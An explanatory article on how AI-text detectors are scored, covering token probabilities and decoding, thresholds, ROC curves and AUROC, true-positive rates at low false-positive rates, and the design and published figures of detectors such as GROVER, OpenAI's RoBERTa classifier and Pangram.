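# Accuracy and AUROC of AI-Text Detectors, and Why False Positives Matter

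## What a detector's score and error rates mean

An AI-text detector is a program that estimates whether a person or a large language model wrote a given text. Teachers use detectors to check student essays, and editors, employers and moderators of online platforms use them too. Builders and sellers usually report a detector's quality as accuracy, as AUROC (a measure of how well it ranks AI texts above human ones), or as the share of AI texts it catches while wrongly flagging a fixed share of human texts, often 1%. Testers calculate all three from the detector's scores on texts whose origin they already know.

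### How a language model picks its words

A language model processes and generates text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. In OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), 100 tokens come to about 70 English words. The model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the tokens so far. For example, a toy model with only four possible words after "She opened the" might give *door* 0.50, *letter* 0.25, *box* 0.15 and *window* 0.10. Multiplying the probabilities of a passage's tokens gives the probability of the whole passage. This product soon becomes tiny, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. They usually average the resulting log probability per token so that long and short passages can be compared. A higher log probability means the passage is more predictable to the model.

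Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens before it picks one. The formula is −Σ p log₂ p, which gives 1.74 bits for the four words above. If *door* had a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy would drop to 0.24 bits, because the next token would almost certainly be *door*.

A decoding strategy determines how the model picks each token from these probabilities. *Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text* (Jawahar, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan, 2020) describes the common strategies. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, which here is *door*. Beam search keeps several partial continuations and returns the one that scores best. Both give the same output for the same prompt, and both tend to produce generic, repetitive text.

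Most other strategies draw tokens at random. Pure sampling uses the model's probabilities unchanged, so it picks *window* one time in ten. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens. With k = 2, those are *door* and *letter*, with probabilities of two thirds and one third. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.8, that set is *door*, *letter* and *box*, but after a prompt with one obvious continuation it may be a single token. Temperature changes the probabilities before the draw by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling. A temperature of 0.5 increases the probability of *door* to 0.72, while a temperature of 2 reduces it to 0.37 and increases that of *window* to 0.17.

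Greedy decoding, top-k, top-p and low temperatures make a model choose its most likely words more often. People choose words without regard to the model's probabilities, so their texts tend to contain more tokens that the model ranks low. Several detectors rely on this difference, so changing the decoding strategy can change their results.

### From a score to a verdict

A detector computes a number that need not be a probability. DetectGPT, a method from Stanford, has a second model rewrite small parts of a passage many times and measures how far the passage's log probability drops on average. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, found that a drop of slightly under 0.1 separated human and AI texts well in four kinds of writing. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked language models to estimate what share of a text AI had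 produced, from 0 to 1, and counted 0.5 or more as AI. A score of 0.3 would therefore count as AI on the first scale and human on the second. A score of 0.9 from any detector does not, by itself, mean a 90% chance that AI wrote the text.

A detector flags a text as AI-written when its score is above a chosen threshold, and the choice strongly affects how many human-written texts it wrongly flags. Da Silva Gameiro, Kucharavy and Dolamic (2024), in *LLM Detectors Still Fall Short of Real World*, tested the commercial detector GPTZero on short news texts. At its default setting, GPTZero flagged fewer than 0.3% of the human-written texts. To compare it with other detectors, they moved the threshold until it flagged 5% of them. Setting a threshold for a known false positive rate requires a calibration set of human-written texts, kept separate from the training and test data.

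Once the threshold stands, every text falls into one of four boxes. "Positive" means that the detector says AI.

| | Detector flags the text | Detector passes the text |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrote it | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| A person wrote it | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

The basic measures are ratios of these counts:

- accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)
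- true-positive rate (TPR) = TP / (TP + FN)
- false-positive rate (FPR) = FP / (FP + TN)

TPR, often called recall or sensitivity, is the share of AI-written texts that the detector flags. FPR is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags, and specificity is 1 − FPR. "False positive" sometimes refers to the opposite error. Jawahar and colleagues, for example, inspected 100 "false positives" that were machine-written product reviews their detector had classified as human-written, which are false negatives in the table above. It therefore helps to check how an unfamiliar paper uses the term.

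TPR is calculated only from AI texts and FPR only from human texts, so neither depends on the base rate, the share of AI texts among all the texts checked. Accuracy does, because it combines both groups. So does the positive predictive value, TP / (TP + FP), which is the share of flagged texts that are AI-written.

### Ten texts, one ROC curve

An invented test with ten texts is enough to show how the measures relate. The detector gives five human texts the scores 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.55 and 0.70, and five AI texts the scores 0.40, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. Lowering the threshold step by step produces this:

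| Threshold | AI texts flagged | Human texts flagged | TPR | FPR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.65 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.58 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.50 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 0.38 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.00 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

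Each row is a point on a graph with FPR along the bottom and TPR up the side. The line through the points is the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve, a name that comes from wartime radar. It starts at the bottom left, where the detector flags nothing, and climbs in steps to the top right, where it flags everything. The table lists every threshold at which the line turns a corner. (Accuracy reaches 0.8 at three thresholds whose false-positive rates run from zero to 40%, an early hint of its limits.)

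AUROC is the area under this curve, but it can be calculated without drawing it. It equals the share of all possible pairs of one AI text and one human text in which the AI text has the higher score. A tie counts as half a pair. Here there are 25 pairs. The AI text at 0.40 outranks three human texts, the one at 0.60 outranks four, and the remaining three each outrank all five. That makes 3 + 4 + 15 = 22 correctly ranked pairs, so the AUROC is 22/25 = 0.88.

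The area under the curve is also 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.88. Each step to the right on the curve represents one human text, and the curve's height at that step is the share of AI texts that score higher than that text, so the total area is the share of all AI-human pairs in which the AI text scores higher. AUROC is therefore the probability that a random AI text scores higher than a random human text, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for chance.

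The AUROC calculation does not use a threshold. Moving the threshold from 0.75 to 0.38 raises TPR from 0.6 to 1.0 and FPR from 0 to 0.4, while AUROC stays at 0.88. Squaring all ten scores would also leave AUROC at 0.88, because it depends only on their order. A teacher cannot tell from AUROC how many honest students a detector will flag, because that depends on the threshold.

Each false-positive rate (FPR) corresponds to one point on the ROC curve. In the invented test, the detector catches 60% of the AI texts at 0% FPR and 80% at 20% FPR. "TPR at 1% FPR" is the same kind of figure, but this test is too small to measure it. With only five human texts, a single false positive makes the FPR 20%. Measuring a 1% FPR requires at least 100 human texts, and a stable estimate requires far more.

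An AUROC can also fall below 0.5, which means the detector tends to score human texts as more likely to be AI than actual AI texts. Mitchell and colleagues tested entropy as a detector, treating high average entropy as a sign of AI. Its AUROC averaged 0.57 on news articles but 0.38 on short stories, where treating low entropy as the sign of AI would have given 0.62.

An older test is easy to confuse with AUROC. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) tested its detector on pairs of news articles, one human-written and one machine-written, with the same headline, date and other details, and counted how often the machine-written article got the higher score. This test compares each AI text only with its partner, while AUROC compares it with every human text, so the two results can differ widely. If the ten invented texts above were paired by rank, with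 the lowest-scoring AI text matched to the lowest-scoring human text and so on up, the detector would order all five pairs correctly and score 100%, even though its AUROC is 0.88.

### Four kinds of detector

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples of human and AI text. An early example is GROVER, which Zellers and colleagues built both to write fake news and to detect it. To make the detector, they added a final layer to the language model and trained it on 5,000 human and 5,000 generated articles. OpenAI similarly trained RoBERTa, a language model that reads text in both directions and does not write, to recognise the output of the company's generator GPT-2.

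Zero-shot detectors use the probabilities of an existing language model and need no labelled examples. The simplest method flags a text as AI-written if its average log probability is high. Others use entropy, the rank of each token among the model's predictions, or, like DetectGPT, how the log probability changes after small rewrites.

The newest approach, used by Desai and colleagues, is to prompt a language model to assess whether a text is AI-generated. The prompt includes the text and written instructions, and the model's output combines words and numbers, often with reasons.

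Watermark detectors test for a statistical pattern that the generator added to the text while producing it. The tester needs the right key, and the method cannot identify text from a generator that adds no watermark. However, *Sem-Detect* (2026) notes that some watermarks come with a mathematical guarantee on the false-positive rate.

The overview in *M-DAIGT* (2025) lists the same four kinds of detector under slightly different names, while *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) has only two, watermarking and everything else. A detector's category matters less than whether it was trained on labelled texts and whether it needs the cooperation of whoever runs the generator.

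### The trouble with "zero-shot"

The term "zero-shot" obscures the first of those facts. Mitchell and colleagues use it for methods that don't learn the difference between human and AI text from samples of either. Jawahar and colleagues use it the same way. They note that the GROVER generator can serve as a zero-shot detector through the probabilities it computes, but they group the GROVER detector with the classifiers because its final layer is trained. The RoBERTa detectors are also classifiers.

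In other papers, "zero-shot" describes the test rather than the detector, meaning that a classifier trained on text from one generator is tested on text from another without further training. In *On the Zero-Shot Generalization of Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a separate classifier on the output of each of 13 generators and tested it on the others. Classifiers trained on a medium-sized model's output often worked well on text from a larger version of that model, but none worked well on text from all 13 generators.

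*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* uses both meanings. Its main text defines zero-shot detection as the use of a generative model that "does not undergo additional training". In an appendix, researchers from the Middlebury Institute measure the "zero-shot capacity" of the trained GROVER classifier on text from versions of GPT-2 that they had adapted to extremist writing. Later surveys also mix the two meanings. *Machine Generated Text* (2022) puts GROVER under the heading "Zero-shot Approach", a few lines after describing how such a detector is trained on a labelled dataset. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* defines the term even more loosely, as detection without fine-tuning on labelled examples "from the target generator". Taken literally, that definition makes OpenAI's RoBERTa detector a zero-shot detector for every model except GPT-2.

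Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues conclude that the three zero-shot detectors they tested were all unreliable on short news posts. They tested Fast-DetectGPT, which uses a model's probabilities, the commercial GPTZero, and OpenAI's RoBERTa detector. They admit that the RoBERTa detector is not zero-shot "per se", but others commonly benchmark it as if it were. A poor score for RoBERTa in such a comparison shows how badly a classifier trained on GPT-2 text performs on text from newer generators. It is not evidence against methods that use word probabilities. *When Detection Fails* (2025) uses the term "off-the-shelf" for detectors that a tester applies as supplied, which would avoid the confusion.

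"Zero-shot" has another meaning, common now that language models are used as detectors. A "zero-shot prompt", such as the one Desai and colleagues used, contains instructions but no worked examples. The term refers only to the prompt, not to what the model saw in training.

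## Choosing a measure: accuracy, AUROC or detection at a fixed false-positive rate

Accuracy is the easiest measure to understand and the easiest to inflate. Suppose AI wrote 5% of the essays that a school collects. A program that labels every essay human-written is 95% accurate, even though it catches none of the AI essays. A detector that flags 90% of the AI essays and 6% of the human ones has a lower accuracy of 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.94 = 93.8%.

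Accuracy = π × TPR + (1 − π) × (1 − FPR), where π is the base rate. A detector that catches half of the AI texts and flags 1% of the human ones is 97% accurate on the school's essays. On a collection in which AI wrote three quarters of the texts, the same detector at the same threshold is 62% accurate. *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026) tested classifiers on a set with that mix, where a program that calls everything AI would be 75% accurate. F1, another common measure, is the harmonic mean of TPR and the positive predictive value. It can mislead in the same way, since the same program would have an F1 of 0.86 on that set.

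Balanced accuracy, the average of TPR and 1 − FPR, removes the effect of the base rate, so both of these useless programs score 50%. But it still depends on the threshold, and it gives equal weight to missing AI text and wrongly flagging human text. That may suit someone filtering spam, but it doesn't suit a teacher deciding whether to accuse a student.

### Why researchers report AUROC

AUROC avoids both problems, since neither the threshold nor the base rate affects it. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) varied the share of AI respondents in a pool from 5% to 50%, and AUROC stayed within 0.003 of 0.744. (This works only if a respondent's score does not depend on who else is in the pool, as was the case there.)

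AUROC is convenient for comparing methods whose scores are on different scales, such as average log probability, average token rank and DetectGPT's drop after rewriting. Mitchell and colleagues used it to compare all three. On news articles written by the model GPT-NeoX, DetectGPT reached an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier zero-shot method. Later work continued to use AUROC. In *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) justify choosing it as their main measure by citing its use by the developers of two earlier detectors, Fast-DetectGPT and Lastde.

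AUROC also helps explain why a detector fails. *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* compared classifiers whose errors on unfamiliar texts varied greatly at the default threshold of 0.5. One version of RoBERTa had an AUROC of 0.995 on those texts. Its scores separated human from AI texts almost perfectly, so a better threshold could have removed most of its errors. Another version, trained on different data, had an AUROC of 0.806 and a high false-positive rate. Moving its threshold would mostly have exchanged false positives for missed AI texts.

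### Two detectors with an AUROC of 0.95

Two detectors can have the same AUROC and be very different to use. Suppose one detector's scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 for human texts and another with mean d for AI texts, both with a standard deviation of 1. AUROC is the probability that a random AI text scores higher than a random human text. The AI score minus the human score follows a bell curve with mean d and variance 1 + 1 = 2, so this probability is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Since Φ(1.645) = 0.95, an AUROC of 0.95 means that d = 1.645 × √2 = 2.33.

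A threshold t flags a share Φ(−t) of the human texts and Φ(d − t) of the AI texts. Flagging 1% of the human texts requires a t of 2.33, which is also the mean of the AI scores, so the detector catches 50% of the AI texts. At an FPR of 0.1%, t is 3.09 and the TPR is Φ(−0.76), or 22%. At an FPR of 0.01%, t is 3.72 and the TPR is 8%.

A different detector might give 90% of AI texts a higher score than any human text but be unable to tell the other 10% from human writing. Compared with a random human text, an AI text from the first group always scores higher, and one from the second group does so half the time. The AUROC is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, as before. A threshold that flags 1% of human texts catches all of the first group and 1% of the second, or 90.1% of AI texts overall.

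| FPR | TPR, bell-curve detector | TPR, 90/10 detector |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 95% |
| 20% | 93% | 92% |
| 5% | 75% | 90.5% |
| 1% | 50% | 90.1% |
| 0.1% | 22% | 90.0% |
| 0.01% | 8% | 90.0% |

The two ROC curves cross at an FPR of about 17%. Above that rate, the bell-curve detector is slightly better. In the AUROC, this small advantage over more than four fifths of the graph makes up for a very large deficit at the lowest FPRs, which are the only ones a school would use.

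A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 can have a TPR well below 50% at a 1% FPR. Suppose it gives 90% of human texts a lower score than any AI text, but cannot tell the other 10% from AI writing. Its AUROC is 0.95, but flagging 1% of all human texts means flagging a tenth of the inseparable ones, and with them a tenth of the AI texts, so the TPR is 10%. A detector with an even higher AUROC can miss every AI text at that FPR. If 1.1% of human texts outscored every AI text and the detector ranked all the rest perfectly, its AUROC would be 0.989 and its TPR at 1% FPR would be zero.

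### An argument from privacy research

Privacy researchers had the same problem evaluating membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. They usually rated these attacks by accuracy or AUROC. Carlini, Chien and colleagues argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) that both measures were wrong for the purpose.

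"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" compares two hypothetical attacks. The first is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random about the rest. The second has a 50.05% chance of being right about any user. Both have the same accuracy, since 0.1% × 100% + 99.9% × 50% = 50.05%, but only the first seriously harms anyone's privacy.

Carlini and colleagues also examined a real attack, which guesses that a record was in the training data if the model makes only a small error on it. Against an image classifier, its balanced accuracy was 60%, compared with 50% for chance. But it was right about only 48% of the 1% of records that looked most like training data, while it was right about all of the 1% that looked least like it. The detector that can clear most human texts but can't single out AI ones shows the same pattern. They objected to AUROC because it averages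 over every false-positive rate. No attacker would accept an FPR above 50%, but that range supplied more than half of this attack's AUROC.

"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" recommends reporting the true-positive rate at a fixed low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, together with the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which stretch out the left edge. According to the paper, designing for low false-positive rates was already normal in much of computer security. A false positive makes a privacy attack less useful to the attacker, while in text detection it harms the person who wrote the text. In both cases, the right-hand side of the ROC curve, where false-positive rates are high, is irrelevant.

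### The same problem in real detectors

Detection researchers seem to have arrived at the rule partly on their own. In *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, Tufts, Zhao and Li (2024) credit it to two detection papers from 2023, one by Krishna and colleagues on paraphrasing and one by Yang and colleagues on a detector called DNA-GPT, and do not cite the privacy work.

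Tufts and colleagues ran seven detectors on seven kinds of writing, including code, peer reviews and translations, some of them in four languages. They chose datasets that none of the detectors' developers had used. For each task they took 500 human texts and had four models, among them GPT-4o and Llama 3, write 100 texts each. RADAR, Wild and T5Sentinel are trained classifiers, and the other four are zero-shot detectors. The results over the whole dataset were:

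| Detector | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR at 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.85 | 58% | 67% | 72% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.84 | 49% | 61% | 68% |
| LogRank | 0.78 | 9% | 40% | 50% |
| Wild | 0.68 | 11% | 19% | 29% |
| PHD | 0.68 | 8% | 23% | 37% |
| RADAR | 0.60 | 5% | 15% | 27% |
| T5Sentinel | 0.52 | 3% | 9% | 14% |

At this level, the measures mostly rank the same detectors as best. However, LogRank detects 40% of AI texts at a 5% false-positive rate but only 9% at a 1% rate, a drop that its AUROC does little to indicate.

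Individual tasks show much larger disagreements. On peer reviews by GPT-4o, AUROC was 0.9249 for Wild and 0.9247 for Binoculars, which compares the predictions of two related language models. At 1% FPR, Binoculars caught 69% of the AI reviews and Wild caught none. A handful of human reviews must have scored higher on Wild than everything GPT-4o wrote. If the scores had followed the equal bell curves described above, both detectors would have caught about 38%. With 500 human reviews, the 1% threshold depends on about five of them, so neither TPR is exact, but a 69-point gap is too wide to be noise.

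Tufts and colleagues also found that, across all their tasks, detectors and generators, AUROC correlated most strongly with TPR at false-positive rates between 40% and 60%. The correlation was weaker at rates below 20%, but still considerable at around 0.75. They conclude that TPR at a fixed false-positive rate should be the standard measure, while AUROC remains part of a complete evaluation.

*Multi-Level Contextual Token Relation Modeling for Machine-Generated Text Detection* (Wu, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) reports another reversal on answers to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about health, law and other subjects. Binoculars had a higher average AUROC than DetectGPT (0.87 against 0.84), but at 1% FPR it caught only 5% of the AI answers, while DetectGPT caught 38%. The study ran the detectors with an old model, GPT-2, as the scoring model, so this result is a poor guide to Binoculars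 as its developers supply it. On student essays in the same study, Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.97 and caught 85%.

The bell-curve calculation is sometimes close. In tests by Guo and colleagues, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC on news articles averaged 0.9716. Equal bell curves with that AUROC would give a TPR of 64% at 1% FPR and 85% at 5%, and the measured averages were 69% and 85%. But for Binoculars on the TruthfulQA answers, the calculation gives 23%, more than four times the true figure. Nobody can know in advance whether the calculation will be close, so the TPR at a low FPR has to be measured.

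### What papers report in 2026

Papers differ in which measure they emphasize. Guo and colleagues put AUROC in their main tables and TPR at 1% and 5% FPR in an appendix. Wu and colleagues call AUROC their main measure but give TPR at 1% FPR its own table. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* describes AUROC as the standard benchmark measure, then adds TPR at low FPR for people who screen real surveys, where each false positive means discarding a genuine respondent's answers.

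Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, instead use TPR at 1% FPR as their primary measure and AUROC as a secondary one, because false positives can do harm in schools, research and organisations. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) uses TPR at 5% FPR as its main figure on the large benchmark RAID, following that benchmark's rules. *MGTEVAL* (2026), a platform for testing detectors, reports accuracy, F1, AUROC, TPR at both 1% and 0.1% FPR, and the area under the curve of positive predictive value against TPR (AUPR). Unlike AUROC, AUPR changes with the base rate, so a figure from one pool of texts doesn't apply to a pool with a different base rate.

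Evaluations also differ in how they set the threshold. Under RAID's rules, testers set a separate threshold for each kind of writing so that the FPR is exactly 5% in each. *DeBERTa-ConPara* sets one threshold on validation data from its source domain and keeps it for every other test set, on the grounds that someone using a detector on new material has no labelled texts for readjusting it. This is the more realistic test, but the paper picks the threshold that gives the best balanced accuracy. For the bell-curve detector with an AUROC of 0.95, that rule would put the threshold halfway between the two means, where it would flag 12% of human texts, far too many for a detector used to accuse people.

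### When AUROC is the better choice

A developer comparing two ideas for a detector may not know whether it will be used to accuse students, filter spam or clean training data, and these uses call for different thresholds. Choosing a 1% FPR at that stage is somewhat arbitrary, and AUROC at least covers the whole range of thresholds. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) recommends a low FPR for detecting any AI involvement, and AUROC or F1 for finding texts that are largely AI-generated. The second recommendation seems too lenient where a flag leads to a penalty, because people who wrote their own texts face the same risk whichever kind of text the detector is meant to find.

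AUROC also varies less between samples than TPR at a low FPR. With 500 human texts and 100 AI texts, AUROC uses 50,000 comparisons, while the threshold for 1% FPR depends on the few highest-scoring human texts. Wu and colleagues repeated each test five times with different random seeds. When they used average log probability to detect essays by Claude, AUROC was 92.8% and varied by about 0.2 points between runs, while TPR at 1% FPR was 12.4% and varied by 6.3 points. Small differences in TPR at low FPR therefore deserve little trust. Guo and colleagues found that their own detector, Uncertainty++, had a slightly higher AUROC than Lastde++ on encyclopedia passages but a slightly lower TPR at 1% FPR (83.9% against 84.8%). Each dataset had 150 human texts, so 1% is one or two texts, and a gap of one point could easily disappear in another sample.

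Privacy researchers have had the same difficulty. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) re-examined an attack that Carlini and colleagues designed for extremely low false-positive rates. The records the attack flagged at those rates often changed from one run to the next, although its scores still ranked records meaningfully. The paper therefore recommends using the attack to rank records, not to pick out a small set in a single run. For AI-text detectors, this instability is a reason to test on more human texts, not to rely on AUROC to estimate how many AI texts a detector will catch at 1% FPR.

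One compromise is partial AUROC, the area under only the left part of the ROC curve, for example from 0% to 1% FPR. It is usually divided by the width of that part, which makes it the average TPR over that range and gives a perfect detector a score of 1. It is a little under 0.4 for the bell-curve detector in the table above and 0.90 for the 90/10 one. Because it averages many points, it depends less than a single TPR on exactly where the threshold falls. However, it still relies on the same few high-scoring human texts, and it doesn't correspond to any one threshold a user could choose.

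### What a complete report should state

Someone deciding whether to use a detector needs to know its threshold and the TPR and FPR at that threshold. The FPR should be measured on new human texts, where it can be well above the target. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025) set thresholds on a calibration set of reviews from the machine learning conference ICLR and then applied them to other reviews. Binoculars, set for 1% FPR, flagged 2.2% of the human reviews from the same conference. GLTR, an older detector that uses token ranks, was also set for 1% FPR, but it flagged 10.6% of the human reviews from another conference, NeurIPS, in the test with GPT-written reviews. Binoculars had a similar TPR in that test (54.1%, compared with 52.6% for GLTR) but flagged only 0.9% of the human reviews.

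The report should also describe the human texts, the AI texts and how the testers produced them. Perrone and Romano found that at 1% FPR, Fast-DetectGPT caught 91% of texts that language models had written from a topic, but only 31% of human texts that the same models had rewritten. Binoculars caught 94% and 15%, respectively. Someone who saw only the 91% and 94% figures would expect either detector to catch a student who had asked a chatbot to polish an essay. For the same reason, the report should give the generators' names and versions, the prompts and the decoding strategy.

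Each rate also needs a confidence interval. A report can include AUROC as well, preferably with the ROC curve on a logarithmic FPR axis so that readers with a stricter FPR limit can look up the corresponding TPR. An adequate statement, with invented numbers, might read: "We fixed the threshold at 0.82 using 2,000 first-year essays from before 2022. The detector flagged 9 of 1,000 other essays from the same courses (0.9%, 95% interval 0.5% to 1.7%). It also flagged 312 of 400 unedited essays that two named models wrote from the same assignments at temperature 1 (78%, 95% interval 74% to 82%)."

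## Reading the figures for trained classifiers, from GROVER and RoBERTa to commercial tools

If two classifiers differ only in their training examples and are both set to a 1% false-positive rate, one can catch 97% of a set of AI texts and the other 4%. A figure for a trained classifier therefore means little without a description of its training and test texts.

### From language model to detector

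RoBERTa starts out as a general model of English. Its developers hid some of the words in a large collection of text and trained the model to fill them in. A detector developer then continues the training on a different task, with far fewer examples. This is called fine-tuning, and it works as follows:

1. The developer collects human-written and AI-written texts and labels each one.
2. The model converts a text into a list of numbers. A new final layer combines them into a single score s, and the formula p = 1/(1 + e^−s) turns the score into a value between 0 and 1.
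3. The developer's program computes a penalty, which is −ln p for an AI text and −ln(1 − p) for a human one. If p is 0.9, the penalty is 0.11 when AI wrote the text and 2.30 when a person did.
4. The program adjusts all the model's weights slightly to reduce the penalty, then moves on to the next texts.

In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) used the smaller version of RoBERTa, which has 125 million weights and accepts at most the first 512 tokens of a text. They trained each detector on 3,164 human-written abstracts and 3,164 AI rewrites, in batches of eight, with four passes through the set. This required 3,164 weight updates, which is a small training run by current standards.

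A classifier learns to use any difference between the two sets of texts it is trained on, including accidental ones. Nakajima and Mizuno's human abstracts had straight quotation marks and double hyphens, because publishers and databases had simplified the typography, while the AI rewrites had curved quotation marks and real dashes. A classifier could have separated many of them by punctuation alone, and would have scored well on any test set with the same flaw. Nakajima and Mizuno therefore converted all the texts to the simplified typography, which changed 46% of the rewrites and 17% of the human abstracts.

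### GROVER and its own articles

The best-known early figure is GROVER's 92% accuracy. Zellers and colleagues measured it on 8,000 news articles, half of them human-written and half by GROVER, so guessing would score 50%. They tested several detectors against three sizes of the GROVER generator, each time using the top-p setting that had made detection hardest on separate validation articles:

| Detector (number of weights) | Accuracy, largest GROVER (1.5 billion) | Accuracy, middle GROVER (355 million) | Accuracy, smallest GROVER (124 million) |
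|---|---|---|---|
| GROVER (1.5 billion) | 91.6% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| GROVER (355 million) | 79.5% | 91.0% | 98.7% |
| GPT-2 (355 million) | 70.1% | 77.2% | 88.0% |
| BERT-Large (340 million) | 68.0% | 78.9% | 93.7% |
| FastText (11 million) | 63.8% | 65.4% | 70.0% |

BERT, like RoBERTa, uses context from both directions, while FastText uses only words and short word sequences. The GROVER paper's abstract gives 73% accuracy for the best detectors other than GROVER, slightly more than the 70.1% in its results table for the largest generator.

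The 92% was measured under conditions that strongly favoured the detector. It started from a copy of GROVER saved after 700,000 training steps, and the generator was the same model after 800,000 steps. The detector was also trained on 5,000 of the generator's articles. When Zellers and colleagues trained it on only 16 to 256 articles from the largest GROVER and filled out the training set with articles from the middle-sized one, accuracy was about 78%. Without the substitutes, it was around 50%, no better than guessing. But a GROVER detector trained on GROVER articles transferred well to another generator, recognising news written by the largest GPT-2 with 96% accuracy.

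Accuracy on a test split evenly between human and AI articles also doesn't determine the false-positive rate. At 91.6% accuracy, the false-positive and false-negative rates add up to 16.8%, so the false-positive rate could be anywhere from zero to 16.8%.

### OpenAI's detectors of 2019 and 2023

OpenAI's RoBERTa detector reached about 95% accuracy on text from the largest GPT-2, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. The test used passages of 510 tokens, 5,000 from GPT-2 and 5,000 from WebText, the collection of web pages on which OpenAI had trained GPT-2. The researchers also varied the size of the generator. A detector trained on the smallest GPT-2 was 99.3% accurate on that model's text but 79.3% accurate on text from the largest. One trained on the largest GPT-2 stayed between 96.0% and 96.9% on all four sizes. (These results are for top-p sampling,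 and accuracy also depended on the decoding strategy.)

When OpenAI released the largest GPT-2, it wrote that the detector, at 95% accuracy, was too inaccurate to use alone and needed support from human judgment and metadata (information about a text's source). A few months earlier, it had estimated that a deployed detector would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99% on many kinds of generated text.

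The company tried again in January 2023, two months after it released ChatGPT. It fine-tuned a language model on pairs of human and AI texts on the same topic. The AI texts came from many models, including some built by other organisations. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reports a true-positive rate of 26% and a false-positive rate of 9% on a "challenge set" of English texts. The classifier was therefore less than three times as likely to flag an AI text as it was to flag a human one, and its balanced accuracy was 58.5%. The announcement does not describe the set, but the name suggests that OpenAI chose difficult texts, so the classifier may have done better on ordinary ones.

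OpenAI warned that the classifier was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters, performed much worse in languages other than English, and sometimes gave wrong answers with extremely high confidence on texts unlike its training data. It withdrew the tool on July 20, 2023, citing its "low rate of accuracy".

### How the commercial detectors work

Pangram is the commercial detector with the best-documented design. In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024), Emi and Spero, who work for the company, describe a neural network whose training starts with about 28 million human-written documents from 2021 or earlier. They have a language model write a "synthetic mirror" with similar content for each human text used in training. For an essay, the model writes a title for it and then a new essay with that title. This makes it harder for the network to rely on topic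 to tell human and AI text apart.

Adding more random examples soon stopped helping because the network already classified nearly all of them correctly and so learned almost nothing from them. Emi and Spero therefore ran the partly trained network on the whole pool of human texts to find those it misclassified as AI. They added these texts and their mirrors to the training set, retrained the network and repeated the search. This method, called hard negative mining, directly targets false positives and works best on the kinds of writing in the pool.

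In one experiment, Emi and Spero left all email out of the training data and tested the detector on emails from Enron, a bankrupt energy company. It flagged 0.8% of the human emails and missed about 2% of the AI imitations. After they added Enron emails to the training data, it made no errors on 1,000 held-out Enron emails.

GPTZero and Originality.ai publish less about their methods. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025) describes GPTZero as a classifier that processes a document sentence by sentence. The research organisation Epoch AI describes it as relying on perplexity, which is high when a text's average log probability is low, and burstiness, or how much perplexity varies within the text. GPTZero's exact mix of methods is not public. Epoch AI describes Originality.ai as a classifier trained on a large labelled collection.

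### A comparison on 1,992 human texts

Vendors' own figures favour their products. In Pangram's 2024 benchmark, for example, Pangram was 99% accurate, while GPTZero missed 10% of the AI texts and Originality.ai flagged 9% of the human ones. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) independently compared all three, along with OpenAI's RoBERTa detector for GPT-2. They are economists at the University of Chicago and declared no conflict of interest.

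The dataset contains 1,992 human passages written before 2020: 1,000 novel excerpts, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. For every passage, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart of similar length on the same topic, at a temperature of 0.7.

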